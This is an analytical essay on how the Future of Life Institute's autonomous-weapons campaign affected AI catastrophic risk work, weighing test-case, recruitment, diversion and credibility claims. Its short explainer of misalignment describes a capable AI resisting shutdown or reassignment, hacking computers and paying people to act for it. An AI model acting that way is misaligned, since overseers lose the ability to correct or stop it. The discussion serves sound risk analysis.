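# Whether the campaign against autonomous weapons broadened or diluted the AI catastrophic risk agenda

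## The campaign, the AI risk agenda and the four claims in dispute

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Since 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, has campaigned for an international treaty against such weapons. FLI is also prominent in the AI catastrophic risk agenda, the research, funding and policy work that aims to prevent disasters from advanced AI, above all the loss of human control over it. People who care about that agenda disagree about how the weapons campaign affected it. Some think the campaign brought in new people and gave governments a manageable place to start. Others think autonomous weapons were a poor place to start, or that the campaign used up money and attention and damaged trust. Many of these critics come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to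 where they do the most good, and so ranks causes against each other.

### Autonomous weapons and misalignment

The campaign began in July 2015 with the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (the 2015 letter), in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The signatories gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet pre-set criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions for those weapons. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) explains that FLI does not object to missile defence either, because its targets are not human.

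Misalignment is a different problem, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) gives the example of a system asked to cut traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs. It might retime the traffic lights, but it might also close every bridge from five to ten in the morning, which would reduce congestion and also stop people getting to work.

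With a weak system this is a nuisance. The worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would outperform everyone at most of those tasks. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) explains why a capable system might be hard to correct. If it picks whatever actions best complete its task, it has reason to avoid anything that would stop it from finishing, including people switching it off or giving it another job. It would not need a robot body. FLI's FAQ points out that such a system could use an internet connection to make money on financial markets, hack computers or pay people to act for it.

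The two problems are largely separate, because an autonomous weapon can cause a disaster by doing exactly what a dictator ordered, while a misaligned system can do enormous harm that nobody ordered. A weapons treaty would not cover a misaligned system running in a commercial data centre, and completely solving misalignment would, among other things, make a warlord's drones more obedient. The problems overlap when a weapon behaves in ways its operators did not intend.

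### Why the same people took up both

The founding research paper already covered both autonomous weapons and the long-term risks of AI. Russell and his co-authors listed the weapons among the short-term topics in law and ethics, asking whether they could comply with humanitarian law and whether anyone could enforce a ban. They also used the phrase "meaningful human control" for both problems. The short-term half of the paper applies it to vehicles and weapons, where the issue is whether a person approves each action or only supervises, and the long-term half applies it to very general systems that might resist correction. To someone who thinks in those terms, the weapons question looks like an early and simple case of the problem of controlling more general systems.

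The two efforts also shared people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the research priorities and, according to KCUR's *Researchers Warn Against 'Autonomous Weapons' Arms Race* (2015), had the idea for the weapons letter. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge reported in *Researchers urge UN to ban autonomous weapons* that its co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price had signed the letter, as had its advisers Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

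The 2015 signatories argued that if one major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was virtually inevitable, and that cheap weapons needing no rare materials would soon reach terrorists and warlords. People who worry about AGI fear a similar race, in which each developer cuts corners on safety to avoid coming second. The signatories also had a professional motive, since they did not want weapons to turn the public against AI as a whole.

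The 2015 letter contains nothing about misalignment, AGI or superintelligence. A researcher could sign it while thinking all three were science fiction, so if the letter helped the catastrophic risk agenda, it did so indirectly.

### FLI's main steps, 2014 to 2025

Most of these dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*.

- **May 2014.** Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI.
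- **2–5 January 2015.** About 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics met in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI, as Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of the year, recounts.
- **January 2015.** The conference produced an open letter in support of the research priorities, which thousands of people went on to sign.
- **1 July 2015.** FLI announced its first AI safety grants, to 37 research teams.
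- **28 July 2015.** Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh presented the 2015 letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, with more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers already behind it by the count of Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*.
- **January 2017.** A second conference, at Asilomar in California, led to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for AI research and for its long-term risks.
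- **November 2017.** FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which small autonomous weapons have become cheap and common.
- **June 2018.** FLI published a pledge whose signatories hold that nobody should ever delegate to a machine the decision to take a human life.
- **March 2023.** FLI called on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, a call that Silicon Valley did not heed, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes.
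- **22 October 2025.** FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, a condition that Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, and until there is strong public support.

### The four claims

The test-case claim is that governing autonomous weapons is a tractable rehearsal and precedent for governing advanced AI. Aguirre (2020) argued for it at length in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*. Jones argued more starkly that if states cannot avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, it is nearly impossible to see how they could avoid a reckless race to AGI. A binding weapons agreement would support the claim, especially if negotiators on advanced AI then borrowed its wording, methods or people. Talks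 that ended without agreement would count against it, as would rules for advanced AI that developed independently of the weapons talks. Supporters could make the claim unfalsifiable by calling a treaty a success and a failed negotiation a valuable lesson, so a failure should support the claim only if someone can name the lesson and show that a later negotiator used it.

The recruitment claim is that the weapons issue drew AI researchers towards concern about catastrophic AI risk. Convincing evidence would be a researcher who had no interest in AI risk before July 2015, took up the weapons issue, then moved on to misalignment and says that the weapons issue was the reason. Famous signatures are much weaker evidence. Conn lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft among the leading signatories of the 2015 letter, but the weapons issue recruited neither of them. Both had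 already given feedback on the research-priorities document, and Horvitz had helped chair a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09. Less prominent signatories are a better test. Stop Killer Robots (2015), the coalition of campaign groups, gives a later count, taken from FLI, of 2,981 AI and robotics researchers. If most of the less prominent ones signed and never touched catastrophic risk again, the claim will be hard to defend.

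According to the diversion claim, the weapons issue took attention or money that would otherwise have gone to misalignment. It is easy to believe that the weapons work used these resources, but much harder to show that they would have gone to misalignment instead. A donor who gives only to disarmament has diverted nothing. A donor, employee or journalist who dropped misalignment to work on weapons would be evidence for the claim. Continued growth in money and coverage for misalignment during the campaign would be evidence against it, though not conclusive, since they might have grown faster without the campaign. The diversion claim is also easy to confuse with the argument that effective altruists should not put effort into a ban. Kyle Bogosian, a soldier, made that argument in a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, largely because the case that the weapons do harm seemed weak. Someone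 can accept that argument without believing that the campaign took resources from misalignment.

People concerned about autonomous weapons make the opposite complaint, that superintelligence gets too much attention. In its October 2015 FAQ, FLI addressed whether superintelligence was distracting people from surveillance and the battlefield, and answered that both the near-term and the long-term problems are very important. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons had recently received little attention compared with superintelligent AGI. This is evidence against the claim that the campaign crowded out concern about AGI, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss in the early years, when few people supported work on misalignment and each one mattered more.

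The credibility claim is that the campaign used up trust or goodwill that later AI governance would need. It appeared in comments under Aguirre's essay. One commenter expected a weapons treaty to improve neither military AI nor the development of AGI, and feared that it would "spend all the goodwill" available for global rules. Another argued that because the same people work on both issues, poor judgement about weapons would make it harder for them to win trust for laws on alignment. Aguirre replied that there was no obvious reason to think goodwill towards international agreements is finite, and he expected one agreement to make the next easier.

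If an official, officer or company executive cited the weapons campaign as a reason to discount later proposals, that would be direct evidence for the credibility claim. FLI's continued access to governments is some evidence against it. By FLI's own account, Tegmark testified on general-purpose AI in the European Parliament in 2022, spoke at the AI Insight Forum in 2023 and briefed members of the US House of Representatives on deepfakes in 2024. But access is only a loose measure of trust, and officials who had quietly decided to ignore FLI would leave no record of it.

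### "Broadened" and "diluted"

Neither "broadened" nor "diluted" has a single meaning. An agenda can broaden by attracting more people, gaining allies or covering more kinds of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* shows 34,378 signatures for the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons and 11,251 for the research priorities letter. The recruitment claim, however, is about how many of the weapons letter's signatories ever joined the catastrophic risk agenda, which these counts don't measure. The allies are easier to see. FLI's news pages report that in September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations. As for kinds of risk, Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*,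 written for donors, argues that the weapons could worsen great-power war, nuclear stability and AI safety together.

Dilution can mean less money for work on misalignment, less attention to it, or a blurred message, with the public picturing an armed robot when it hears "dangerous AI". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) anticipated the last problem. In its 2015 FAQ, it complained that most media outlets reduced the concern about superintelligence to something like the *Terminator* films, when the likelier danger was a system with harmless-sounding goals that someone had specified badly. FLI's own message became clearer over the next two years. In its *2017 Annual Report*, Tegmark called the 2015 letter on research priorities vague and praised the Asilomar Principles for mentioning superintelligence and existential risk explicitly. The same report celebrates *Slaughterbots*, but it can't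 show how outsiders understood the messages about existential risk and autonomous weapons together.

The campaign could have both broadened and diluted the AI risk agenda. For example, it could have brought a few hundred researchers into the field while leaving newspaper readers with the wrong idea of what those researchers worry about.

### The counterfactual problem

Each of the four claims compares what happened with what would have happened without the campaign. Nobody can observe the latter, because there is no second AI research community in which Russell never proposed the letter.

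Other things were changing at the same time. FLI's FAQ describes surprising progress in image and speech recognition in the five years or so before 2015, and heavy investment by large technology firms. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The Puerto Rico conference and the first grants, also FLI's work, came just before the 2015 letter. If AI researchers worried more about catastrophic risk in 2018 than in 2014, any of these could be the reason.

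It is also unclear which counterfactual to use. The effort to ban autonomous weapons began before FLI joined it. Russell and his co-authors cite a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that argued for a ban, and according to Jones, states had been discussing the issue since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Without FLI, human rights groups would probably still have led a campaign, but with fewer AI researchers involved. Compared with that scenario, FLI deserves less credit for putting the weapons on the agenda and less blame for the press coverage that followed. It is still responsible for how it spent its own time and money, and for linking the weapons issue to AI safety in the public mind.

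Commenters on Aguirre's essay had the same difficulty with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. One blamed the treaty for holding back the space industry. Another replied that the fair comparison is with a world in which the United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed to keep weapons out of space. The second commenter was right about the comparison, but neither had a way to make it.

### The kinds of evidence

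No single source can supply the missing comparison, so the case for or against each claim has to rest on several partial comparisons. Only the experiments have a real control group, and they cover a small part of the dispute.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and calculations | Whether a claim is coherent, and how much is at stake if its premises are true | Whether the premises are true |
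| The diplomatic record | What states agreed to, and where the talks stuck | Whether anyone governing advanced AI learned from it |
| Accounts and grants | Who paid for what, and when | Where the money would otherwise have gone |
| Surveys | What researchers or the public believed at a given date | What changed their minds |
| Signature lists | Who backed which cause, and in what order | How much thought lay behind a signature |
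| Personal testimony | Why one person says they changed course | How many others did the same, and how well they remember |
| Experiments on attention | Whether hearing about one AI risk lowers concern about another | Whether the effect lasts, or holds for officials and donors |
| The conduct of AI companies up to late 2026 | Whether limits on weapons survive pressure from a government | Whether the campaign had anything to do with those limits |

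## The argument that a weapons treaty would prepare the way for governing advanced AI

Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, published the fullest version of the test-case claim in November 2020, on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on misalignment. Aguirre had the impression that parts of effective altruism were sceptical about the weapons issue, but had not seen the sceptics' reasons in writing. Aguirre gave three reasons to care about it: the weapons could be cheap tools of mass killing, they could cause wars, and governing them would provide practice and a precedent for governing AGI.

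### Aguirre's case

Aguirre began by listing parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Developers of both have a natural reason to race, and the race is dangerous. Militaries and governments will inevitably help develop the weapons and could well help develop AGI. People working on either will probably keep secrets, and some of what they learn will be dangerous to spread. Both technologies raise concerns about unpredictability, loss of control, and who is responsible for what a machine does. Finally, early versions of both are dangerous because they work badly, and later versions because they work well. An early weapon might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, while a later one might kill exactly the people a dictator wants dead.

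It is much easier to build a weapon that kills effectively than one that obeys the laws of war, and Aguirre suspected that a law-abiding weapon might need something close to AGI. If the weapon can refuse a commander's illegal order, its makers have built an armed machine that disobeys people, which is roughly what misalignment researchers are trying to avoid. If it can't refuse, the army loses the protection of having soldiers who won't take part in a massacre.

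Weapons that fight other weapons add another problem, because a commander wants to predict what a weapon will do, but an enemy can exploit a predictable machine. One researcher on LessWrong saw interesting possibilities for governance in the essay but no technical safety topic that the weapons made more relevant. Aguirre answered that safety researchers could study how to make a system predictable to its owner without letting an enemy exploit it, since rival AI systems of other kinds might face the same problem. Another commenter replied that security depends on understandable behaviour anyway, and that if an AGI's designers had to cope with an adversary, things would already have gone badly wrong.

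The political part of the argument is stronger. The OECD and other AI governance bodies tend to leave out military matters to make agreement easier. But in the worst kind of AGI race, military power would be the main thing at stake. Somebody would have to get rival armed forces to accept limits on AI, and Aguirre doubted that the methods and institutions for doing so would appear quickly or without earlier work. Autonomous weapons were unpopular and had no strong lobby, so they offered the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to practise agreeing to such limits.

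Aguirre had in mind a treaty that would prohibit some well-defined classes of autonomous weapons, not all of them. It would start with those that are easy to abuse and give major powers little advantage, such as swarms of small drones that hunt people. It would probably still allow defences against missiles and other unmanned objects, as well as weapons that don't injure anyone. States would negotiate over everything in between, and could add rules on the spread, tracking, attribution and human control of the weapons that remained legal.

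In a piece for FLI five months earlier, Jones argued that letting machines decide to kill people would set a moral precedent, making it difficult to insist on human responsibility for subtler decisions in courts and hospitals, or for what more powerful AI does later. That is plausible, but people could just as easily treat killing as a special case, and a state could forbid machines to kill while still letting them deny bail.

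The argument requires that states can agree on autonomous weapons, that governing those weapons resembles governing AGI in the ways that matter, and that success carries over. These conditions are difficult to meet together. AGI's developers will value it enormously, so the easier the weapons are to regulate, the less a treaty proves about AGI. Aguirre came close to admitting this on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kyle Bogosian had suggested that states could more easily agree about things like internet connectivity, and Aguirre answered that if agreement there was possible, that might be a sign that it wasn't worth much. A critic could say the same of a ban on weapons that the major powers don't especially want.

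### Whether states can agree

In 2020 there was some evidence that AI researchers and the public supported restricting autonomous weapons. In polling for the Asilomar Principles, leading AI researchers gave their strongest support to the principle against an arms race in these weapons. In one public survey, 61% opposed the weapons and 22% supported them, and in a European poll 73% favoured a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned both public polls, and Aguirre admitted that the public probably understood little about the subject and could change its mind. A reader brought up another survey, in which AI researchers were more willing to work for the US Defense Department than the public debate suggested. Someone pointed out in reply that few researchers had answered that survey and that it had no direct question about autonomous weapons.

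Bogosian, who had opposed work on a ban since 2017, didn't believe that the weapons were an easy case, because defence companies and anyone worried about national security could lobby for them. He granted that they looked relatively easy compared with other military technology in 2020, but expected this to change to the extent that they became useful on the battlefield. Aguirre had argued that few if any arms companies were making money from the weapons a treaty might prohibit, and that they could profit from defences against them. Another reader objected that a company that sells defences against a weapon has a reason to oppose a ban on it. Aguirre agreed that this was probably true, but thought it more important that arms makers would lose possible future sales rather than existing ones.

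*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) helps sort out this disagreement. Arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how a country weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible it is, and feasibility depends partly on whether countries can be clear about what they are agreeing to. The polls are about how horrible the weapons are, while Bogosian was talking about their military value, which has gone up.

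The article's co-author Paul Scharre is a former soldier who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, that a global ban on autonomous weapons was "just not realistic". None of the major military powers supported one. In Ukraine, jamming was cutting the links between drones and their pilots, which gave armies a reason to want drones that need no pilot. Bogosian's prediction has held up well.

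Scharre saw a chance for a ban on weapons that target people, as opposed to tanks, ships and radars. Armies need such weapons less, and the public finds them more repellent. There is also a moral difference, because a soldier can escape an anti-tank weapon by leaving the tank, but has no similar way to escape a weapon that targets people. Such a ban is close to the core of Aguirre's proposal. So the narrow treaty still looks possible, while the general ban that Jones called the ideal outcome looks much less so.

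### Where to draw the line

Even the narrow treaty needs a definition that states can apply. Ben Pace, one of the most detailed critics on LessWrong, compared Aguirre's plan to a country with no drug laws that starts by banning the sale of poison and works out the rules for medicines later. He accepted the logic but doubted that autonomous weapons were as simple a case as poison. He thought they looked more like fake news, which everyone can agree social networks shouldn't spread, although nobody can write the rule against it.

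Pace was especially doubtful about requiring a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, because an army could satisfy the rule by putting someone in an office to press "confirm" without really understanding the trade-offs the software was making. Aguirre replied that the task was hard but worth trying, and that experts with very different views had produced plenty of good ideas when FLI put them in a room. Pace wanted a workable proposal before the campaign began, and expected any campaign without one to do more harm than good.

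Academic work gives him some support. In a 2019 paper, Matthijs Maas used the history of nuclear weapons to ask whether arms control could work for military AI. He concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate because many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", which complicated systems produce even when everyone does their job. A person supervising such a system may be unable to prevent these accidents.

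Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer nevertheless think human control is the right thing to regulate. In the article that IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* summarises, they argue that autonomous weapons, unlike other weapons, cannot be banned as a category, and they want rules requiring meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) instead singles out weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, and argues that rules for them have to start from how the systems behave technically. These proposals would regulate different things, and such disagreement after years of debate makes a quick, clean precedent less likely.

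Scharre's line between people and objects is easier to understand than any line based on autonomy, but it may not be easier to enforce. One reader of Aguirre's essay asked why a system built to attack military vehicles couldn't attack civilian ones. Aguirre answered that people mostly use antitank weapons on tanks. But he concedes in his notes to the essay that armies might quickly repurpose small drones for other targets, and that turning a non-lethal weapon into a lethal one might only require running the same software on different hardware. Another LessWrong commenter thought this made the weapons more or less inevitable, since universities, farm technology companies and Amazon were all developing the same navigation software. Aguirre accepted that nobody could keep home-made versions away from determined people forever, but he wanted to prevent an open arms race between major powers,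 which would produce far more dangerous weapons than amateurs could.

This difficulty is one reason a weapons treaty could be a useful test case, because anyone who regulates advanced AI will also have to distinguish dangerous software from harmless software that looks the same from outside. If negotiators on autonomous weapons found a way to do that and to check compliance, their method would be worth copying. A treaty that avoided the problem would be easier to get but much less useful as practice.

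### How closely the weapons resemble AGI

Pace's other main objection was that AGI might have nothing to do with the military. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from attempts to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services, and he didn't see why treaties about warfare would be the right tool in that case. Aguirre conceded that if AGI developed in the private sector and governments played only a secondary part, work on autonomous weapons would set less of a precedent and the OECD's work would matter more. But he argued that nobody knew which would happen, so it made sense to prepare for both. Pace agreed that this was a reason to do some of the work.

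Pace's 30% now looks too low. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre guessed that the US military was, charitably, five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten. The leading systems come from companies that sell them to the public. Governments have still become involved, largely through computer chips. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, including those designed in China and made in Taiwan. Aguirre was right that states would treat advanced AI as a matter of national power. But a treaty on small, cheap drones would teach them little about controlling AI through a supply chain with a few choke points. Bogosian had listed supercomputing among the better places to practise.

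Scharre also disputes the parallel with a race. In March 2020 he said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that if there was an arms race in autonomous weapons, it was a strange one, because hardly anyone was building them. Political scientists use "arms race" to mean military spending above normal levels, usually because rivals are trying to outdo each other. In 2025 he still saw no arms race in military AI, citing a Bloomberg estimate that AI accounted for about 1% of the US defence budget. He preferred to call it a competition to adopt the technology. If he is right, a treaty could prevent a future race but would not show that states can stop one already under way, which an agreement on AGI might have to do.

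Aguirre had written that a treaty would set a precedent by recognising that cooperation serves every participant's interests. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that participants in an arms race may already know this and still not cooperate, because each fears that the others will cheat. They lack a mechanism that makes cooperation stable. Aguirre accepted the correction, which implies that a treaty with inspections that rivals trust would be much better preparation for governing AGI than one that merely declares a shared interest.

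Cheating would also harm different parties in the two cases. A country that secretly builds autonomous weapons gains an advantage over those that comply with the treaty, while a misaligned AGI may harm its own developer first. This should make agreement on AGI easier, provided that developers believe in the danger, but the weapons talks give them no reason to believe in it.

Some scholars would start from a different precedent. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that AGI is likely to follow the path of other "non-kinetic" technologies, which don't work by physical force, and recommends studying how states managed or failed to control earlier information technologies. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports a similar disagreement over nuclear treaties, which some people find helpful for thinking about competition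 in AI and others find an irrelevant distraction. AI is also broader than any weapon. A CNAS summary compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have many peaceful uses.

Bogosian objected that a complete ban would deny armed forces the chance to use autonomous weapons to learn how to build AI that behaves safely in difficult situations. He wanted to prepare for safe and responsible development, and wrote that "we don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI." Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon. He said engineers could practise on defensive and non-lethal systems, and society could practise deciding what to delegate to machines in other areas, such as judicial review.

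Bogosian wanted engineers to learn how to make machines reliable, while Aguirre wanted governments to learn how to agree on prohibitions. Which skill is more useful depends on what one wants for AGI. FLI's position has changed, and since its October 2025 statement it has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A partial weapons ban is better practice for that than for the responsible development Bogosian had in mind.

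### The treaties each side cited

In a 2020 interview, Scharre gave the best argument that success on autonomous weapons would carry over to advanced AI. He thought it logical for someone worried about long-term AI risk to want rules on autonomous weapons, even if the particular rules didn't matter much and the stakes were "certainly not existential". Officials, scientists, soldiers and campaigners who reached an agreement together would, he thought, build "institutional muscle memory" and know each other the next time. His example was the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose people and relationships came out of the successful efforts to ban landmines and then cluster munitions.

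That example also shows the limits of muscle memory, since people who have won twice with one method will probably use it again, whether or not it fits. In 2025 Scharre thought that some of the campaigners were working from the successes of the post-Cold War years, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made countries see landmines quite differently. Landmines had also been easier to discuss, because everyone could point to one and agree on what it did to people. When people hear "autonomous weapon", one may imagine a robot vacuum cleaner with a gun and another the Terminator.

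Bogosian brought up the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. He regarded it as already banning one kind of autonomous weapon, because a landmine explodes without anyone choosing the victim. He asked whether the treaty had taught anyone much about coordinating on AGI, and said he didn't know. Aguirre thought the treaty was a good thing but the wrong analogy. Legal scholars also disagree about its lessons for weapons. Activists took it as a model for a complete ban, but *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* draws on an earlier agreement, the 1996 protocol that restricted the use of landmines, to argue that regulation would work better than prohibition.

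Aguirre preferred the Biological Weapons Convention. He said that the world had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology, though he didn't specify what, and that it had left the biotechnology industry healthier by sparing it a reputation for making horrifying weapons. Jones used the convention to argue that a treaty can do good without a way to enforce it.

A newer study makes the convention look more like a warning. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Major powers blocked a verification protocol for the biological weapons treaty in 2001, so each member largely judges its own compliance. The study predicts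 the same for military AI if it follows that path. An unverified norm may be enough when most countries don't want the weapon anyway, but it would be a poor model for AGI, because one developer who cheated could cause a catastrophe.

Aguirre also cited the Outer Space Treaty, which he called almost unreservedly good. A LessWrong commenter who had once asked legal experts about it remembered them describing a mess that nobody expected to last. Another replied that governments could have updated the treaty and that its drafters weren't to blame if they hadn't. The critic answered that such neglect is predictable, because abolishing a rule is much harder than passing one, so anyone who proposes a treaty should count the neglect among its drawbacks. This seems right, especially for AI, where a definition from 2020 could be useless a few years later.

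Tefera and colleagues cite the treaty on cluster munitions as their hopeful precedent. In 2007 a group of states gave up on the CCW, where any member can block a decision, and started what became the Oslo Process. They agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, but not the United States, Russia or China. Tefera and colleagues argue that it still damages the reputations of countries that use the weapons.

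The missing signatures would be a far bigger problem for AGI, since the leading developers are in the United States and China. Reputational damage also depends on people seeing the violation. Cluster bombs leave behind unexploded munitions and injured children, but nobody outside a data centre can see what kind of system is being trained inside it.

### Whether the campaign would cost trust

The credibility claim applies the precedent argument in reverse. If a good treaty makes the next one easier, a bad treaty or an annoying campaign might make it harder. Aguirre told Pace that he saw no reason to think of goodwill as finite, but allowed that it might sometimes work like political capital, which can run out. He also said that if he had to choose, a treaty on powerful AI would clearly matter more than one on weapons.

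Pace then explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. He argued that when a regulator does a lot of damage, people in the field start treating it as an enemy, and he gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example. If campaigners pushed through a costly and pointless rule about military AI, AI companies would expect more of the same and resist later regulation. This mechanism is real, but it applies poorly to a weapons treaty, which would mainly bind armed forces. A ban on drones that hunt people would barely affect most AI companies.

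Oliver Habryka, also on LessWrong, argued more broadly that most regulation does more harm than good and that FLI had not shown this case was different. He also disliked how it campaigned, with viral videos and strong rhetoric but little careful analysis of whether regulation could backfire. He said he found the test-case framing less compelling because poor judgement about the weapons would reduce trust on alignment laws.

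Aguirre first answered that the US military will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever FLI does, and that an international agreement would make better policies possible. He also thought Habryka should have compared the treaty with arms control agreements rather than domestic business regulation. Habryka replied that both have to be simple, easy to check and workable between parties who don't trust each other, so they probably fail in similar ways. By the end, Aguirre was relying on the argument that leaving the weapons alone could end extremely badly, while the harm from a well-designed treaty seemed mild at worst.

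Aguirre makes the stronger argument on whether to want a treaty, but it doesn't quite answer Habryka's objection about trust. However, if the treaty is a good idea, campaigning for it shows good judgement and should earn trust. Habryka's objection therefore depends on the earlier disputes about whether states can agree and whether anyone can draw the line, and it adds little for someone who already sides with Aguirre on those. Habryka also described only his own loss of trust, and offered no example of an official who had become less willing to listen.

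Aguirre had heard a more specific and, he said, "pernicious" worry that campaigning against autonomous weapons antagonises the US military and government and so reduces influence on other matters. He answered that limits on the weapons serve American security, and that policymakers risked missing this because they weren't hearing enough from AI experts. He added that the government and the armed forces are huge organisations with many different interests.

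The point about national security doesn't answer the worry, because officials can resent advice that is good for them. The point about size is better, since irritating one office need not make another unwilling to listen. Aguirre also said that American policy already largely ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, even while the United States argued against a treaty. That would make the disagreement smaller than it looks, but he admitted that others read the policy differently. Scharre described it on FLI's podcast as a stricter review procedure for such weapons.

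Jones had called for urgent action to stigmatise autonomous weapons, but Bogosian feared that this would work mainly in the United States and other liberal democracies, which might then give the weapons up without getting anything in return. Aguirre found this very strange, since countries have to regard something as wrong, and be willing in principle to forgo it, before they can agree to give it up. Bogosian replied that he was thinking more of telling people, before any agreement existed, not to build the weapons. He added that a country that wants to deter its rivals from building a weapon also has to be willing in principle to build it. Both have a point, and the danger Bogosian described is greatest if the stigma spreads but no treaty follows.

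### What a failed test would show

Jones warns that failure to govern autonomous weapons would make a reckless race to AGI almost unavoidable. This follows from calling the weapons the easiest case, since military powers that can't manage them have little hope of managing AGI. But the inference holds only if efforts to govern the weapons fail for a reason that would also apply to AGI.

States might refuse a treaty for several reasons. If they refuse because the weapons are too useful in war, that is little evidence of how they would treat a technology that might escape its owner's control. If they refuse because nobody can check what software a drone is running, the outlook for AGI is worse, although inspectors might still be able to keep track of large data centres. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, an account of the talks by the disarmament group Project Ploughshares, blames a lack of political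 will, and perhaps imagination, and says that governments and campaigners understood the issues well enough. That would be discouraging for AGI too, because it would mean that expert warnings, including some from leading AI scientists, were not enough. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) also calls the issue a test, but only of whether states can collectively govern new technologies of warfare. Failure on that narrower test would be easier to interpret.

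The failure to get a treaty might also be specific to the CCW. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared*, the landmine campaign left that forum after one failed effort in 1996 and the cluster munitions campaign after one in 2006, and both won their treaties elsewhere. The campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles over ten years. If it failed because the CCW lets any state block a decision, people negotiating over AGI should choose a forum without that rule. That lesson is useful, but it could already be drawn from the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns before FLI existed.

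## The argument over whether autonomous weapons deserve priority

Autonomous weapons might belong on the catastrophic risk agenda because of the harm they could do themselves, even if a weapons treaty offered no lessons for governing AGI. Aguirre's other two arguments in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, about mass killing and war, concerned this direct harm. Bogosian disputed both in the comments.

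### How effective altruists rank causes

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an extra person can do the most good on problems that are big, solvable and neglected. The three factors multiply. Scale is the good done by solving one per cent of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar or worker represents.

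A terrible problem can be a low priority, either because nobody knows how to fix it or because thousands of people are already trying. Anyone arguing that autonomous weapons deserve priority therefore has to show that they are harmful and that a dollar spent on reducing that harm would do more good than a dollar spent on something else.

Many effective altruists also give great weight to future generations, so they treat human extinction as much worse than a disaster that kills most people. The largest estimates of harm from autonomous weapons come from scenarios involving nuclear war. Some researchers think humanity would survive even a nuclear war that killed more than 90% of people, while others think the survivors might slowly die out. Anyone who expects humanity to survive such a war, and cares mostly about extinction, will rank misaligned AI above autonomous weapons.

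Aguirre claimed that the weapons issue did well on all three factors, because the stakes were high, few companies had a strong interest in the weapons, and only a small number of organisations were working hard on them. Bogosian wanted a comparison with campaigns on other new military technology, such as hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyberweapons. Aguirre answered that those deserved more attention too, but that this was no reason to ignore autonomous weapons. That is true, but it doesn't help a donor who can fund only one campaign choose between them, and Bogosian didn't make the comparison either.

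### Drones as weapons of mass destruction

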